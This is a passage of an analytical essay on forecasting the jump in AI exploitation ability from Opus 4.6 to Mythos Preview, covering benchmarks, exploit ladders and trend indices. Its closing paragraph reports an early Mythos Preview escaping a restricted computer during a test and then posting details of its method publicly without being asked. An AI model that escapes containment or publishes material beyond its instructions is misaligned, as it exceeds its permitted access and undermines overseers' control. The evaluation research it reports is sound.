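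Researchers chose some of the metrics late. Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 the Firefox task earlier, but only later turned it into a formal evaluation, with a fixed number of attempts and half marks for partial control. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared more than a month after the announcement. The size of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview depends heavily on the measure. Mythos Preview scored 1.2 times as high as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, ten times as high on ExploitGym, and roughly 70 times as high on the Firefox evaluation.

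The size of the gap between models also depends on how a single test is scored. ExploitGym counts an attack only if it uses the assigned flaw. Counting any successful attack raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio from ten to six. On the ExploitBench leaderboard, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. But their average scores were 9.90 and 5.51 out of 16, a ratio of 1.8. Someone who already knows the results can choose a measure that shows a sudden jump or one that shows a moderate gain, much as researchers chose BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves.

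People can also recognize a precursor only after the capability has appeared. Control inside V8's sandbox now looks like a natural warning sign of full exploitation because Mythos Preview went from one to the other. But many other abilities had also improved before April 2026, and people would have picked out different ones as warning signs if a different capability had appeared.

The new benchmarks still show that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at exploitation in several kinds of software, and they can track later models. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. ExploitBench can help check that prediction, because "as capable" could be defined as running code on about 18 of the 41 flaws under the same limits. It can't show that anyone could have predicted in February how Mythos Preview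 would score, because the benchmark and its scores did not exist then.

### Would a ladder have given warning?

Lee and Brumley argue that pass-or-fail tests hide how far a model gets before it fails. Their argument suggests that measuring partial progress might have made the jump less surprising. Opus 4.6 was among the first Claude models to make progress inside V8's sandbox, so if ExploitBench had existed in February, evaluators would have seen partial success where a pass-or-fail test recorded a zero.

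Two features of the ladder support this objection. Its tiers follow the order in which human experts develop an exploit, so nobody needed Mythos Preview's results to choose them. A model also can't normally reach a higher tier without first reaching the one below, which makes the lower tier a more convincing precursor than a test that only correlates with exploitation.

A forecaster still could not have told from the scores how soon the next step would come. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 26 flaws between them and never got outside it. If those were 26 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the chance of getting outside would be 11% per flaw. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws. Even a forecaster who knew that number in advance and used the upper bound would have expected it to get outside on about four, but it got outside on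 21.

Success inside the sandbox also doesn't predict which model will get further. Among the four public models in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at that stage, but only GPT-5.5 got any further. Mythos Preview did best of all, but it was also the most expensive to run, at about $204 per attempt compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Because only one model succeeded on many flaws, price predicts exploitation as well as the ladder does.

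The OSS-Fuzz results give another reason for doubt, because Anthropic says it runs that tiered test regularly. Opus 4.6 never reached the top tier in about 7,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its expected number of successes in that many runs at about three. Mythos Preview reached the top tier ten times. On the two lowest tiers, it produced only a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. Doubling Opus 4.6's results on every tier would have predicted two crashes at the third tier and none at the top.

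A ladder might have supported a simpler warning that doesn't need an exact date, such as "start preparing safeguards once any model gains control inside the sandbox". But testing Opus 4.6 at its release on 5 February would have left only 19 days to prepare before Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Testing unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 would have allowed more time.

Showing that the ladder could have warned Anthropic would require a record dated before 24 February. It would need to include the scores of Opus 4.6 and several earlier models on each tier, a rule for turning those scores into a forecast, and a probability that the next model would run its own code on, say, at least ten of the 41 flaws. It would also have to fix the budget, the number of attempts and the defences. Other developers' models should get the same forecasts, because a rule that predicts a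 breakthrough every few months will eventually be right. Without such a record, the ladder is a plausible account of what evaluators could have noticed, and the next large jump is the first real chance to test it.

### Was the model off trend?

The system card was also the first in which Anthropic tracked progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This general score uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model the second line started with.

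The highest ratio is the least reliable. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, it comes from starting the second line at Opus 4.6. That line then depends on only two models released two months apart, so a delay of a few weeks would change its slope considerably. Anthropic says Mythos Preview appears to be above the earlier trend, but the estimate has large error bars, partly because few of Anthropic's benchmarks are hard enough for the model. It also warns that choosing other reasonable benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

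A model's distance from the trend line depends less on those dates. A comment under the essay quotes the system card for Opus 4.7, which puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 1.0 point above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead and Opus 4.7 less than one month. Anthropic had chosen its measure by the time Opus 4.7 came out, so that model's result is a fairer test of whether progress had permanently sped up, and it shows no sign of that. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size.

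Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the index. He relies on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. The LessWrong essay reports that Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and that at least one older model's score on the graph doesn't match the published figure. Marcus's broader claim, that progress in software tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence, doesn't depend on the graph and would apply even if the model were far ahead in hacking.

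Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its public general index have risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Its cyber index, based on about fifteen benchmarks, puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Analysts in April didn't have those two, so the seven-month figure depends partly on metrics chosen late.

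The lack of hard tests also helps explain why people disagreed. *How good is Mythos?* concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were tied on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations. Epoch AI replied that some of those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the benchmarks people used to compare the models were nearly saturated.

A model can be close to trend on a general score and far from it on one capability simply because the general score includes so much else. Suppose cyber tests make up 5% of an index that works like an average. If a model is seven months ahead on those tests and exactly on trend everywhere else, its overall lead is

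7 · 0.05 = 0.35 months

or about 11 days. No graph of the index would show that.

A modest lead in general ability can also produce a large jump on a single test, because the index's formula is an S-shaped curve. Going from 1% to 72% on the Firefox test is an increase of about 5.6 in the logarithm of the odds. Mythos Preview was roughly 8.1 points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, of which the normal trend would have supplied 2.3 points in two months. If the Firefox results depend only on the index, each point adds about 0.69 to the log odds, and a model exactly on trend in April would have had log odds of

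−4.6 + 0.69 · 2.3 ≈ −3.0

That is a success rate of about 5%. The other 5.8 points raise it to 72%. At the normal pace, a Claude model would have reached 72% in early September, seven months after Opus 4.6.

The calculation uses rough figures, and a forecaster could not have done it in February because the 0.69 comes from Mythos Preview's own result. But it shows that the Firefox jump is compatible with a general lead of five months and no particular strength in exploitation. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for cyber skills also includes five months, so the indices can't show whether the model was further ahead in exploitation than in its other abilities.

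Evidence on finding flaws suggests that the gains were uneven even within hacking. The companies and projects that Epoch AI tracked recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than in their 2025 baseline, but they also had far more money to spend on searching, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less clear.

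### What evaluators can settle in advance

A developer can define a dangerous capability before any model has it. Anthropic did this for AI research in its policy, setting a threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. When Mythos Preview's index score rose above trend, the company could check the model against that threshold. It decided that the model had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The decision relied mainly on staff experience, so a definition set in advance doesn't guarantee an objective test. For hacking, Anthropic says it did not withhold the model from general release because of the policy's requirements. An equivalent definition for hacking might specify a defended browser, a budget and a success rate.

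Forecasts are more useful when forecasters record them before the result. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used general capability scores to predict on 7 April that METR would give Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The LessWrong essay used Anthropic's index to estimate 87 hours for the same model. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish between these estimates, so forecasters also need to specify a test that can prove a forecast wrong.

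Some forecasts would reveal too much if a developer published them in full. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws they had found because nobody had patched them yet. For some of their findings, they published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and promised to release the documents later. A laboratory could register sensitive forecasts in the same way, but it would have to register all of them. Otherwise it could later reveal only the ones that came true.

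A benchmark stays useful for longer if it includes tasks that no current model can do. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, tests whether models can complete attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on it, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and the later Mythos 5 36.7%. No one could have predicted from Gemini 3 Pro's score when models would start to succeed, but the benchmark could measure their progress once they did. Designers should confirm that a human expert can complete each task, to rule out zeros caused by impossible tasks.

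Evaluators also need to look for capabilities they have no test for. Anthropic gave outside partners an early version of Mythos Preview to test its cyber capabilities however they chose, and its own staff asked the model to look for unknown flaws in real software. One series of about a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Such a search can show that a capability exists, but evaluators can't measure how much better the new model is unless they give older models the same search and budget.

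Ordinary use can reveal behaviour that planned tests miss. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents when staff used Mythos Preview, mostly with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic's automated audits had not clearly shown how serious such behaviour could be, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.
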